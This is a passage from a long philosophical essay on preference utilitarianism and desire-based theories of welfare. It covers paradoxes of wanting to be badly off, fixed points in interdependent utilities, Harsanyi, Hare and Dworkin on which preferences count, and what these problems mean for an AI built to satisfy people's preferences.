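If the desire had a strength of only 4, his welfare would be −2 and there would be no paradox.

The paradox can also concern a whole life. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* quotes a case from Ben Bradley (2007) in which Epimenides wants an apple with strength 5, doesn't get it, and wants with strength 10 that his life go badly. His life is worth 5 if that wish is satisfied and −15 if it isn't, so either assumption leads to a contradiction.

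Heathwood shows that the paradox doesn't need a theory of welfare, so it also applies to an AI that is only supposed to satisfy preferences. The man could want his balance of satisfied over frustrated desires to be negative, and the paradox would arise in the same way. Or he could have a single desire, that none of his desires be satisfied. Heathwood calls these "everyone's paradoxes". An AI that measured its success by subtracting frustrated desires from satisfied ones could not work out how well it was doing for this man.

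### Is such a desire possible?

One response is to deny that anyone can have the desire. Skow makes the best case he can for this before rejecting it. If we take desire in the behavioural sense, each desire divides the ways the world could be into those it favours and those it doesn't. The man's supposed desire can't divide them consistently, so he doesn't have it. He may sincerely believe he does, perhaps because he paid a hypnotist to give it to him, but he must really want something else, such as the frustration of all his other desires.

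This has odd consequences. Imagine that someone wants salty peanuts with strength 20 and wants to be badly off with strength 10. He can't resist the peanuts, so his welfare is 20 − 10 = 10 and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens. When its strength falls below 10, the contradiction appears, so at that moment he must stop wanting to be badly off. Yet as far as he can tell, only his desire for peanuts has changed. It is hard to avoid this by denying that anyone ever wants to be badly off. Skow imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who fully understands what welfare is and says he wants his own to be negative.

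The denial would also have to cover pairs of people. Suppose A wants only that B be well off, and B wants only that A be badly off. If A is well off, then B is too, because A has what he wants. But B is well off only if A is badly off. So we would have to say that two people can't have these desires at the same time, which seems very hard to believe, since each could have his desire if the other wanted something else.

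Bradley rejected the denial because it relies on the theory in question. Someone who thinks welfare is just pleasure sees nothing contradictory in a man who wants to be badly off. Skow is less sure that this objection is serious, since there may be no neutral way to decide which desires are possible. Heathwood is more sympathetic to the denial and compares it to accepted answers to the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false." He leaves open which solution is right, but thinks that whatever solves the paradoxes about desire in general will also solve the one about welfare.

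### Satisfying a desire to a degree

In Skow's own solution, people can want to be badly off, but desires can be satisfied to different degrees, from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied). Each desire contributes to a person's welfare its strength multiplied by its degree of satisfaction.

Suppose the man's welfare at any moment can't go above some number M or below −M. His wish to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M. The simplest assumption is that its degree falls in a straight line in between, so that at welfare W the degree is −W/M. His total welfare is then:

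W = −6 − 10W/M

Solving for W gives −6M/(M + 10). If M is 20, W is −4, and the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2. We can check this by trying several values:

| Suppose his welfare is | Degree to which he gets his wish | Then his welfare comes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 1 | 4 |
| −10 | 0.5 | −1 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 20 | −1 | −16 |

Only −4 is returned unchanged by the rule, which makes it the rule's only "fixed point". The man's wish has improved his life a little, from −6 to −4, but he is still badly off.

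Skow doesn't think the straight line is very plausible, but his solution only needs the degree to change continuously, without jumps. As we suppose higher levels of welfare, the number in the last column falls from 4 to −16, so at some point it must equal the level we supposed. This also works if there is no limit to how well or badly off someone can be.

A solution can exist without being easy to reach. If an AI started by guessing 0 and kept replacing its guess with the result, it would get −6, then −3, then −4.5, then −3.75, and so on toward −4. But suppose the man's wish is completely satisfied at −2 and completely frustrated at 2, with a straight line in between. The solution is now −1, with the wish satisfied to degree 0.75. Starting from 0, the AI would get −6 and then alternate forever between 4 and −16, the two answers that made up the paradox, so it would have to solve the equation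 another way.

As the range narrows further, the solution gets closer to 0, and with no range at all there is no solution. The desire is then fully satisfied whenever welfare is below 0 and not satisfied at all otherwise. Skow calls this a sharp cut-off desire, and he has to deny that anyone can have one.

Someone might object that he has often had this desire in a bad mood, when learning that his welfare was negative would have satisfied him completely and nothing else would have satisfied him at all. Skow answers that satisfying a desire is different from feeling satisfied, so the objector can't discover how the desire's satisfaction varies just by imagining how he would feel. For readers who still think satisfaction is all or nothing, Skow suggests letting welfare depend on how close each desire is to being satisfied, which leaves the mathematics the same.

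Skow admits he has no general theory of degrees of desire satisfaction. If someone wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01, he suspects the desire is satisfied to some positive degree, but he can't say how slow the runner would have to be for the desire to count as frustrated.

So both solutions deny that some desires are possible. Skow denies fewer, and people are less likely to insist on the ones he denies. But an AI may also receive written instructions, and someone could write "make sure my total is below zero, and count anything else as complete failure". Skow's point about what we can learn from introspection doesn't apply to written instructions. The best an AI could do is notice that it can't carry out such an instruction and ask what the person meant.

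Some philosophers try to avoid the paradox by basing welfare on what a person judges good for him, rather than on what he desires. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* explains that this works for Epimenides, because it is incoherent to judge that a life that is bad for you is good for you. But the paper also describes a case in which the judgement is coherent. Pythagoras thinks there is something bad about the number ten. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him have come true, and he also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten came true. If this last judgement comes true, it is the tenth to do so, which means that it doesn't come true.

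We can't forbid such judgements as inconsistent. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* compares two people. One judges it good for her to eat Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French food, without realising that the recipes are French, so she has to change her mind about something. The other wants two cakes but can afford only one, and he hasn't made a mistake. Pythagoras hasn't made one either, because his judgement would have caused no trouble if just eight others had come true.

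One could try Skow's method on Pythagoras. If his judgement can come true to some degree d between 0 and 1, his total is 9 + d. If d falls in a straight line from 1 at a total of nine to 0 at a total of ten, then d = 10 − (9 + d), so d is 0.5. But calling "fewer than ten" half true is much less natural than calling someone only slightly badly off. Skow suspects that a desire has degrees only when its object does, and people who care about particular numbers often mean a sharp cut-off.

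### Wanting only to be well off

In a footnote prompted by a referee, Skow considers someone who wants only one thing for its own sake, to be well off. Suppose this desire has strength 10 and, again, that desires are simply satisfied or frustrated. If his welfare is positive, he has what he wants, so his welfare is 10. If his welfare is negative, he doesn't have what he wants, so his welfare is −10. Both answers are consistent, and no further fact about him decides between them. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same problem, since we can consistently call it true or false.

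Degrees of satisfaction don't always settle how well off the person is. If the degree is W/M, then W = 10W/M. When M is 20 the only solution is 0, but when M is 10 every number from −10 to 10 is a solution. If M is 20 and the desire is completely satisfied at 5 and completely frustrated at −5, then 0, 10 and −10 are all solutions. Skow has no settled view about this person and thinks there may be no fact about how well off the person is. Skow notes that a consequentialist, who ranks whole worlds partly by how well off the people in them are, would still need a number.

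Suppose Ana's only preference is that the AI do what she wants, and the AI is deciding whether to make her a cup of tea. If we assume that she wants tea, making it satisfies that preference. If we assume that she wants the AI not to make tea, not making it satisfies the preference equally well. So the AI would have no reason to choose one over the other, and the charge of circularity would be right in her case.

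The real Ana also cares about what she has for dinner. Let g(x) be the utility she gets from an outcome x through all her ordinary wants, so that Thai food, pizza and no dinner give her 10, 6 and 0, as before. Suppose she also values being satisfied for its own sake, and that each unit of her total utility u(x) adds a further k units. Then:

u(x) = g(x) + k × u(x)

When k is 0.5, u(x) is twice g(x), so the dinners are worth 20, 12 and 0. She still ranks them in the same order and would make the same choices between gambles, as she would for any k below 1, including negative values. If she slightly dislikes getting what she wants, so that k is −0.5, Thai food is worth about 6.7, pizza 4 and no dinner 0. An AI could therefore leave "do what I want" out of its calculations and look only at her other wants.

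If k is 1, the equation becomes u(x) = g(x) + u(x), which has no solution unless g(x) is 0. If k is 2, then u(x) = −g(x), and Ana's dinners are worth −10, −6 and 0. She would rank going hungry first because she cares so much about being satisfied. This solves the equation, but it would be perverse for an AI to act on it.

If Ana would rather find a restaurant by herself than have the AI choose it, that is one of her ordinary wants, so it belongs in g(x).

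### Caring about other people's satisfaction

A loop can also involve more than one person. Suppose Ana wants her brother Leo to be satisfied, whatever he wants, and he wants the same for her. To know how satisfied Ana is, an AI has to know how satisfied Leo is, which in turn requires knowing how satisfied Ana is.

In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) study people whose utility depends on their own actions and on other people's utilities. They use three examples from earlier economists to show what can go wrong.

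In the first case, Ana's utility is 1 more than Leo's, and Leo's is 1 more than Ana's. Ana's utility would then have to be 2 more than itself, so there is no solution. If both utilities start at 0 and respond to each other, they rise to 1, then 2, then 3, and never stop.

Suppose instead that each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Then both can have a utility of 0 or both can have a utility of 1. Two people who love each other could both be unhappy or both be happy, and nothing else about their lives decides which. The solution at 0 is less robust, because a little good news would move the couple away from it permanently. If both rise to 0.01, each responds with 0.1, then about 0.32, then about 0.56, and they approach 1.

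The remaining example has exactly one solution, but it makes no sense. Let x₁ be what Ana gets for herself and x₂ what Leo gets for himself. Each person's utility is their own x plus twice the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + 2u₂ and u₂ = x₂ + 2u₁

Solving these gives u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3. If both get 3, both have a utility of −3. They like good things and each other, yet they would be better off without the good things. Ray and Vohra quote David Pearce's explanation from 1983. If Ana loses 1, her utility should first fall by 1. That lowers Leo's by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and so on without limit. The solution is a fixed point, but people who responded to each other this way would move away from it.

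If each of them gives the other's utility a weight of one half instead of 2, we get:

u₁ = (x₁ + 0.5x₂)/0.75

When each gets 3, each has a utility of 6, so their affection makes them better off. If Ana gets 1 more, her utility first rises by 1. Leo's then rises by 0.5, which raises hers by another 0.25, and so on. The increases get smaller, and Ana's add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, which is 1/0.75.

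In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asks when people who care about each other's utility have a unique utility for each way of distributing goods. He shows that we can study well-behaved cases with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. For simple weighted sums like Ana and Leo's, we make a grid with a row and a column for each person. In each person's row, we put a 1 in her own column and minus the weight she gives to each other person in theirs. The diagonal is dominant if every 1 is larger than the sum of the other numbers in its row, ignoring minus signs. We may rescale each person's utility before checking this, because its units are arbitrary. If the diagonal is dominant, each way of distributing goods gives each person exactly one utility, and people's utilities will approach these values as they keep responding to each other.

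For two people, this means that the product of the two weights must be less than 1. A mother can give her son's utility a weight of 2 as long as he gives hers a weight below one half. So the condition doesn't require any particular person to love others less than herself, provided that some people's love is not fully returned.

In a large group, even small weights can cause this problem. Suppose 101 people each give every other person's utility a weight of 0.02. Each person's weights on the others add up to 2, so if everyone gets 3, everyone has a utility of −3, as with Ana and Leo. An AI that served billions of people would have to measure general benevolence very carefully. If it recorded each person's concern for every stranger as even a tiny fixed weight, this faulty measurement could lead it to conclude wrongly that people want less of everything. Bergstrom extends the theory to endless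 sequences of generations who care about each other, where the weights need similar limits.

With smooth weights, we also no longer have to say that the two people Skow described couldn't exist. One of them, A, wants B to be well off, while B wants A to be badly off. Suppose each gets 3 from satisfying his other preferences, A adds half of B's utility to his own, and B subtracts half of A's. Then A has a utility of 3.6 and B has 1.2. If neither has any other preferences, both have 0.

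Ray and Vohra call a system of this kind coherent if it has exactly one solution and its utilities stay bounded. They study people who care about others' actions only because those actions affect the others' utilities. They prove that if the system is coherent, stays coherent when any group's utilities are held fixed, and has no sudden jumps, then whenever nobody can gain by changing her own action alone, no other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off. This holds whether people love or hate each other.

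As Ray and Vohra stress, people often care about what others do rather than how others feel about the result. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each person gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite the dilemma so that each person's payoff depends on the other's, but only if the system is incoherent or jumps. Many of Ana's preferences about Leo also concern what he does. She may want him not to take up smoking even if he would be happy with it. An AI can find out whether Leo smokes without knowing how satisfied anyone is, so this preference doesn't create a loop, but the theorem doesn't apply to it either.

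### Whether altruists lose out

Even when the fixed point exists and is stable, some people complain that it is unfair to altruists. Suppose Ana gives Leo's utility a weight of one half, but Leo cares only about himself. If x₁ is what Ana gets and x₂ is what Leo gets, Ana's utility is x₁ + 0.5x₂ and Leo's is x₂. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would maximise x₁ + 1.5x₂, so anything Leo gets would count 1.5 times as much as anything Ana gets.

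Suppose an AI has one concert ticket, which Ana would enjoy at 1.2 and Leo at 1. If neither cared about the other, the AI would give the ticket to Ana. It would also do so if each gave the other's total satisfaction a weight of one half, because the sum would be 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are Ana's and Leo's own enjoyment. But if only Ana cares about the other person, with the same weight, the AI gives the ticket to Leo, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.2. In a large group of altruists with one selfish member, the altruists' concern for him would count in his favour, and he would lose nothing by not caring about them.

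Rescaling Ana's utility doesn't remove the problem. If we divide it by 1.5 so that her weights add up to 1, the sum becomes about 0.67x₁ + 1.33x₂, and Leo's enjoyment counts twice as much as hers.

A defender of the fixed point can reply that Ana does gain when Leo gets the ticket. If the AI's goal is to satisfy the two of them as far as possible, it should take into account that giving Leo the ticket satisfies both, while giving it to Ana satisfies only her. On this view, the AI is acting on Ana's wish for Leo to get what he wants, not punishing her for being kind.

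This is only partly convincing. Ana gets 0.5 from Leo's evening and would have got 1.2 from her own, so on reflection she would still rather have the ticket herself. Yet her affection for Leo makes the AI give it to him. She accepts that outcome only if she also accepts the AI's rule of adding up utilities, and caring for Leo doesn't commit her to that rule.

The complaint is also about incentives. If people know how the AI decides, they have a reason to appear selfish, or even to become selfish. The defender can reply that this is a problem with the design of the procedure, not with our description of people's preferences. An AI might, for example, follow a rule that people would have agreed to before they knew who would care about whom. That seems right, since people's ability to evade a tax doesn't show that we have measured their incomes wrongly. But an AI that learns from behaviour can't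 so easily separate designing the procedure from describing preferences. If Ana hides her affection to get the ticket, the AI will also describe her preferences wrongly.

How much altruists are owed may depend on how they came to be altruists. If Ana and Leo had agreed to care about each other, and only Ana had kept the agreement, she would have a good case for compensation. If she just happens to love him, it is less clear that anyone owes her anything for it.

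The AI could instead count only what each person wants for themselves, as some preference utilitarians have proposed. Ana would then get the ticket. But suppose Leo most wants his daughter to recover from an illness. Ana, who wants Leo to be satisfied, wants the girl to recover partly for his sake. If the AI ignored his wish because it is about someone else, it would be wrong about what would satisfy him, and therefore about what Ana wants for him. The fixed point avoids this mistake because it counts Ana's concern for Leo and, through it, his concern for other people.

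## Preference utilitarianism: whose preferences count, and which

Preference utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted impartially. Whether an AI should act on Ana's wish for Leo to be satisfied is an old question for them. They also have a good answer to the charge of emptiness, which is that an empty theory rules nothing out and so can't have counterexamples, whereas philosophers have found many counterexamples to preference-based theories. Defenders have revised the theories in response, which would have been pointless if the theories had no content.

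Two famous counterexamples concern welfare, whereas preference utilitarianism is a theory of right action. Satisfying someone's preference may not make her better off, as in the case of the last slice of pizza.

### The addict and the father

Derek Parfit (1984) imagined offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. As Heathwood quotes the case, you would wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the drug would feel pleasant or painful. The desire would begin to hurt if you left it unsatisfied, but Parfit would give you enough of the drug to satisfy it long before then. The rest of your day would be the same as now.

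Parfit imagines giving you an addictive drug that makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. If a life goes better the more satisfied desire it contains, the addiction makes your life much better. A morning desire with a strength of 20, for example, would add 7,300 a year (20 × 365). Parfit thought this conclusion implausible and suggested that we look instead at global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about all of it. Most people would prefer the life without the drug, although it contains less satisfied desire.

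But a theory based on preferences about whole lives has trouble with self-sacrifice. *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Overvold 1980) considers theories that identify a person's interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) sets out the objection. A man sacrifices himself only if he acts voluntarily, knows what he is doing, and chooses something worse for him than an alternative. If he acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants, and if he also knows what he is doing, then according to these theories he does what is best for him. The theories therefore imply that nobody can sacrifice himself. Overvold's example is a father who gives up his life so that his insurance will pay for his four sons' education. According to these theories, he acted in his own best interest.

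This resembles the psychological egoist's mistake, though these theories make a claim about welfare rather than motives. Heathwood notes that in 1977 Amartya Sen had already accused the desire theory of "definitional egoism".

Heathwood thinks self-sacrifice refutes only one kind of desire theory. Take the father who gives up his life for his sons' education, and suppose we add up the satisfied desires in each life he could lead and subtract the frustrated ones. If he had lived, he would have regretted his sons' lost education for a while, but he would have got over it and satisfied many other desires. The long life was better for him, so he knowingly gave up the better life. Heathwood also imagines a good Samaritan who can choose decadence for herself and misery for everyone else, or toil for herself while everyone else flourishes. She knows she would want the decadence once she had it,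 but she still chooses the toil.

Adding up desires brings back the problem of the addict, however. Heathwood thinks that counting only attraction desires deals with both cases.

| The better life for you is the one that | Does the addiction benefit you? | Can the father sacrifice himself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You prefer as a whole, when informed | No, if you would rather not be addicted | No |
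| Contains more satisfied desire | Yes | Yes |
| Contains more satisfied desire for things that appeal to you | No, if the drug has no appeal | Yes |

Overvold preferred to count only desires that involve the person himself. Richard Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), says this restriction requires the person to be alive when he gets what he wants. Brad Hooker, in *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy* (1991), calls Overvold's objection "devastating" and his revision appealing. Heathwood thinks the revision leaves out too much. If Ana most wants her team to win tonight, and it does, something has gone well for her even though the wish was not about her. Brandt rejected the whole desire theory, partly because we don't consider an event worthwhile if we don't like it when it happens.

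The father's case is a much weaker counterexample to a theory of right action. An AI could respect his informed ranking of the two futures without claiming that his choice was good for him, and a capable AI would presumably find another way to pay for college. The addict's case is a problem for a theory of right action that tells an AI to maximise the sum of satisfied desires, because the AI would then have a reason to addict everybody.

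Defenders of the absorption argument need to choose one of these standards and apply it to every case. If they use preferences about whole lives for the addict and sums for the father, they can answer both cases, but they don't have a theory because they are changing the standard to suit each case.

### Harsanyi, Hare and Dworkin

The economist John Harsanyi developed the best-known version of preference utilitarianism. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he defines a person's utility by her "informed" preferences, which are her actual preferences corrected for factual error. He had earlier called these her "true" preferences. He also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone only pretends to have because it is fashionable.

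Harsanyi would ask an addict for his considered judgement. If the addict thinks carefully about the facts, decides to quit and seeks medical help, then quitting is what he really prefers, even if he can seldom resist the drug. If he instead decides after careful reflection to keep using the drug, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather suffer than be unable to think clearly. Another patient might reasonably choose the opposite. Harsanyi saw no rational ground for defining someone else's interests by our own value judgements.

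Harsanyi did make an exception when adding people's preferences together. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he argued that the total should leave out clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

R. M. Hare argued for preference utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that if you say you ought to do something to another person, you must be willing to say the same about a case in which you are that person and have his preferences. To judge that case properly, you have to represent his preferences fully to yourself. Hare thought that doing so necessarily gives you an equally strong preference about what should happen to you if you were in his place.

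Suppose a driver wants to move a stranger's bicycle so that she can park. Her wish has a strength of 5, and the cyclist's wish that she leave it alone has a strength of 2. Once she fully represents his wish to herself, she gains an equally strong preference that nobody move the bicycle if she were in his place. She can now weigh 5 against 2 as if both preferences were her own, and she moves the bicycle.

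Understanding a preference may not lead to sharing it. A torturer may understand his victim's pain very well and use that understanding to make it worse. Hare could answer that the torturer surely doesn't want to be tortured if he ever changes places with the victim. But the torturer can agree and still not care about the victim, who is somebody else. Hare needs the moral word "ought" to connect what the torturer wants for himself in the victim's place with what he wants for the victim.

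Hare's method doesn't exclude malice either, because someone who fully represents a sadist's preferences has to represent the cruel ones. He instead distinguished everyday moral rules from the critical thinking we use to choose them. Thinking critically, we would choose rules against cruelty, since victims nearly always mind it more than their tormentors enjoy it. If a fanatic really did care more than all his victims together, Hare accepted that critical thinking would require us to favour the fanatic. He thought such people were very unlikely to exist, and that our horror at the conclusion comes from intuitions suited to the ordinary world.

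The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that some preferences should not count at all. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what you get, from external preferences, about what other people get. In one of his examples, a community decides between a swimming pool and a theatre. The version below uses three people and made-up preference strengths.

| Person | Strength of preference for the pool | Strength of preference for the theatre |
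| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben, who swims | 6 | 0 |
| Ana, who loves plays | 0 | 10 |
| Leo, who would use neither but wants Ben to get his pool | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

If we count only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 10 to 6. If we also count Leo's wish about Ben's share, the pool wins by 12 to 10. Dworkin called this double counting, because Ben benefits from his own preference and again from Leo's.

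Now suppose that Leo doesn't care about Ben but resents Ana, and wants her to go without her theatre. If this wish also has a strength of 6, the numbers in the table don't change, so the sum is the same whether Leo's wish comes from kindness to Ben or spite towards Ana.

Dworkin thought people find utilitarianism attractive because it seems to treat everyone as equals. But if external preferences count, how well someone does depends partly on how much others like or respect her. He imagined racists who want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, when it makes someone's preferences diverge from their own welfare.

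H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody's preference counts twice. Leo has one preference, which counts once, and if we left it out, Leo wouldn't count at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. If Leo had instead had a preference of strength 6 for a football pitch, nobody would have accused him of using someone else's share of influence. But Dworkin could still be right that the result is unfair, because perhaps what Ana gets shouldn't depend on what Leo thinks of her. That is a moral claim, and we can't derive it by adding up people's preferences.

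### Looking for a ground for the restriction

Preference utilitarians therefore face a dilemma. An unrestricted view includes every concern, as the absorption argument requires, but it has results that many people reject. Suppose Ana's preference to stay out of prison has a strength of 1,000, and 2 million strangers each have a preference of strength 0.001 that she be imprisoned. Their preferences add up to 2,000, so on this view the AI should imprison her even if she has done nothing wrong. A restricted view can avoid this by excluding the strangers' preferences, but its defenders need a reason to exclude them. A restricted view also can't guarantee that an AI will respect everything you care about, because some of your preferences may not count.

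Malicious preferences also occur outside philosophers' examples. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as "Joy of Destruction", used to study people's willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi thought that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality should not be counted.

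This is a reasonable answer to the case of the 2 million strangers. It does not depend on their number, and it lets us ignore Leo's spite while counting his kindness. It is also consistent with Harsanyi's own rule against judging other people's interests by our values. Hurting Ana might be in a sadist's interest. Heathwood, for instance, argues that base desires do not refute the desire theory of welfare. Harsanyi can agree that the sadist would benefit and still deny that anyone has a moral reason to benefit him in that way. But this makes goodwill a separate moral premise, which an AI instructed only to satisfy preferences would not have.

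It is also hard to say which preferences are antisocial. A tenant who resents his landlord may be envious, or he may have a fair complaint about the rent. A woman who wants her sister's murderer to suffer in prison may be vindictive, or she may think he deserves it. An AI would have to find out people's motives, which their choices often don't reveal, and then decide which motives are acceptable.

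The argument from goodwill does not fit Harsanyi's later position well. In a note to his 1992 paper, he excludes all external preferences from the social total, along with preferences about things like the distant future. But if I have goodwill towards Leo, I have a reason to care about his hope that his daughter will recover. To exclude kind preferences like this one, Harsanyi needs something like Dworkin's argument about equal treatment.

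The wider exclusion can produce a result that nobody prefers. Suppose an AI can either give Ana and Leo a holiday each, which each would value at 3, or protect a forest for centuries after their deaths, which each would value at 8. If preferences about the distant future don't count, the holidays score 6 and the forest scores 0, so the AI books the holidays, although both Ana and Leo would rather have the forest.

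This is awkward because Harsanyi's most famous argument for utilitarianism relies on unanimity. In 1955 he assumed that the individuals and the social ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the social ranking follows the individuals whenever they all agree, which is called the Pareto principle. He proved that the social ranking must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the Pareto principle applied to everything Ana and Leo prefer, the AI would have to protect the forest. Harsanyi could apply it only to the preferences he counts, but then the theorem would show how to combine those preferences without showing which ones to count.

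*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows Broome in restating Harsanyi's theorems in terms of value rather than preference. This removes the conflict if the holidays really would be better for Ana and Leo. But the theorem would then support an AI that promotes people's good, which is a different goal from satisfying their preferences.

### Animals and outsiders

Excluding external preferences makes it more important to decide whose preferences count. Suppose Ben has a preference of strength 3 for watching two dogs fight. Ana has a preference of strength 5 against the fight, for the dogs' sake, and each dog has a preference of strength 8 not to be in it.

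| Whose preferences count, and which | For the fight | Against the fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Ben's | 3 | 0 |
| All of Ben's and Ana's | 3 | 5 |
| Ben's and Ana's, but only about their own lives | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's, Ana's and the dogs', but only about their own lives | 3 | 16 |

The absorption argument can protect the dogs only through somebody like Ana. If she isn't a principal, or if her concern falls below 3, the AI lets the fight go ahead, though it would hurt the dogs just as much. Likewise, if the AI's only principals are the citizens of one country, it protects foreigners only as far as those citizens care about them. If the dogs' preferences count directly, they have weight whether or not anyone cares about the dogs. Dogs clearly try to avoid injury, which is some reason to think they have preferences in the required sense, and preference utilitarians such as Peter Singer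 have long counted animals.

Defenders of the absorption argument can again reply that the problem is political, because once Ben controls the AI, no argument about whose preferences ought to count will change what it does. This is partly true, since Ana may well do more for the dogs by organising a campaign than by writing a paper on ethics.

But an impartialist, who thinks everyone's preferences matter equally, can answer that Ana's campaign needs an aim. If it succeeds, somebody has to write down whose preferences the AI will serve, and "whoever won" is only one possible answer. Also, dogs, small children and people who will be born next century can't join a political coalition or threaten to leave one, so their treatment depends on what the participants in politics decide they are owed.

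The defender may reply that the impartialist is only expressing one more preference, and that Ana can have an impartial AI if she wins. Hare would have disagreed. By his argument, if Ben says that the AI ought to serve only him, he must accept the same arrangement for a case in which he is one of the dogs. But Ben could avoid this by saying only that he wants the AI to serve him, since Hare allowed that someone who makes no moral judgements can be consistent. The impartialist may therefore be unable to persuade Ben, but "count everyone with preferences equally" still rules out what he wants, so it isn't empty.

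### When some people want others to suffer

If everyone's preferences count, so do those of people who want others to suffer, and such people can cause trouble even without a majority. One version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want after reflection, gives each person a simulated delegate. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. Each delegate must bargain as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, a rule meant to stop a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else.

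Suppose 1 per cent of people are fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can invent. They would accept a lesser punishment if they could be sure of it. The utilities might be:

| Outcome | For each heretic | For each fanatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good future with no punishment | 100 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | −1,000 | 10 |
| The worst possible punishment for heretics | −1,000,000 | 100 |

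If everyone votes for their favourite outcome, a heretic's delegate faces a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment. Her expected utility is −9,901 (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000), and a fanatic's is 1 (0.01 × 100). If they all agree on the lesser punishment, the heretics get −1,000 and the fanatics get 10. Both sides prefer the deal, so the heretics, who make up 99 per cent of humanity, vote for their own punishment.

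One response is that no outcome is so much worse than the others. If the worst punishment were only −2,000, the heretics could expect 79 without a deal (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000), and would refuse the lesser punishment. But they would still give up a little to avoid the risk. The crueller someone's demand for punishment, the more extra resources he could ask for in return for dropping it.

A possible remedy is to count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI's counting it. The fanatics' wish for heretics to suffer would then not count, while Leo's hope for his daughter still would. A natural reason for the rule is that people should have some control over how others' wishes about them affect an AI. But the fanatics might sincerely believe that suffering will save the heretics' souls, and call their wish a form of concern.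 To exclude that wish, the AI would need a view of well-being that the fanatics reject.

### Comparing strengths of preference

All these sums assume that we can compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. Ana's preference for the theatre had a strength of 10, and Ben's for the pool had a strength of 6. But the units of a person's utility are arbitrary, so we could just as well halve all of Ana's numbers. Her 10 would become 5, and the pool would win even without Leo. The choices Ana and Ben would make for themselves don't show which scale is right.

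Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that each person's preferences form a separate ranking, with no obvious link to anyone else's. They still find it implausible that well-being can't be compared between people. If someone gives 5 dollars to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he surely loses much less than the child can expect to gain.

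Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 assumes that the distance between them matters equally for everyone. A person who cares intensely about many things would then have no more influence than one who barely cares about anything.

Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare people. To compare Ana with Ben, I ask whether I would rather be in Ana's position with her attitudes or in Ben's position with his. I try to set aside my own attitudes, as a historian with strong political views tries to be fair to the past. Harsanyi admitted that people might reach somewhat different answers but thought the answers would usually be close.

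Philosophers call these extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman think the idea makes sense, but deny that everyone who was informed and rational, in the usual minimal sense, would share them. They also argue that any theory of well-being built on extended preferences has at least one of three faults: it conflicts with people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons undecided, or makes the connection between what people prefer and what is better for them oddly holistic and ungrounded. They recommend that preference theorists look for another basis for comparison.

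An AI with one principal doesn't need such a basis, because it only has to follow her ranking. If it has two principals who disagree, someone has to give it a common scale before it can choose between the pool and the theatre by adding up their utilities.

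## Preferences after reflection

Suppose Ana wants a theatre and Ben wants a swimming pool. Harsanyi would correct both preferences for factual errors before adding them up. For example, Ana may want the theatre because she expects plays, when its owners plan to stage only musicals. Many philosophers go further and replace a person's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions, which they call idealisation.

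### The better-informed self

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts, while nobody tries to sway her with praise, blame or rewards. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived this process. A man who dislikes all dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the dislike after dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. If he still disliked dogs afterward, Brandt would have to call the dislike rational, even if everyone else thought it was silly.

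Peter Railton (1986) asked what a person, if fully informed, would want for his uninformed self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, knows all about Lonnie's body and makes no errors of reasoning, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Distinguishing the two Lonnies allows for differences in their needs. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a doctor's advice, since he already knows everything, but he may well want Lonnie to ask for some.

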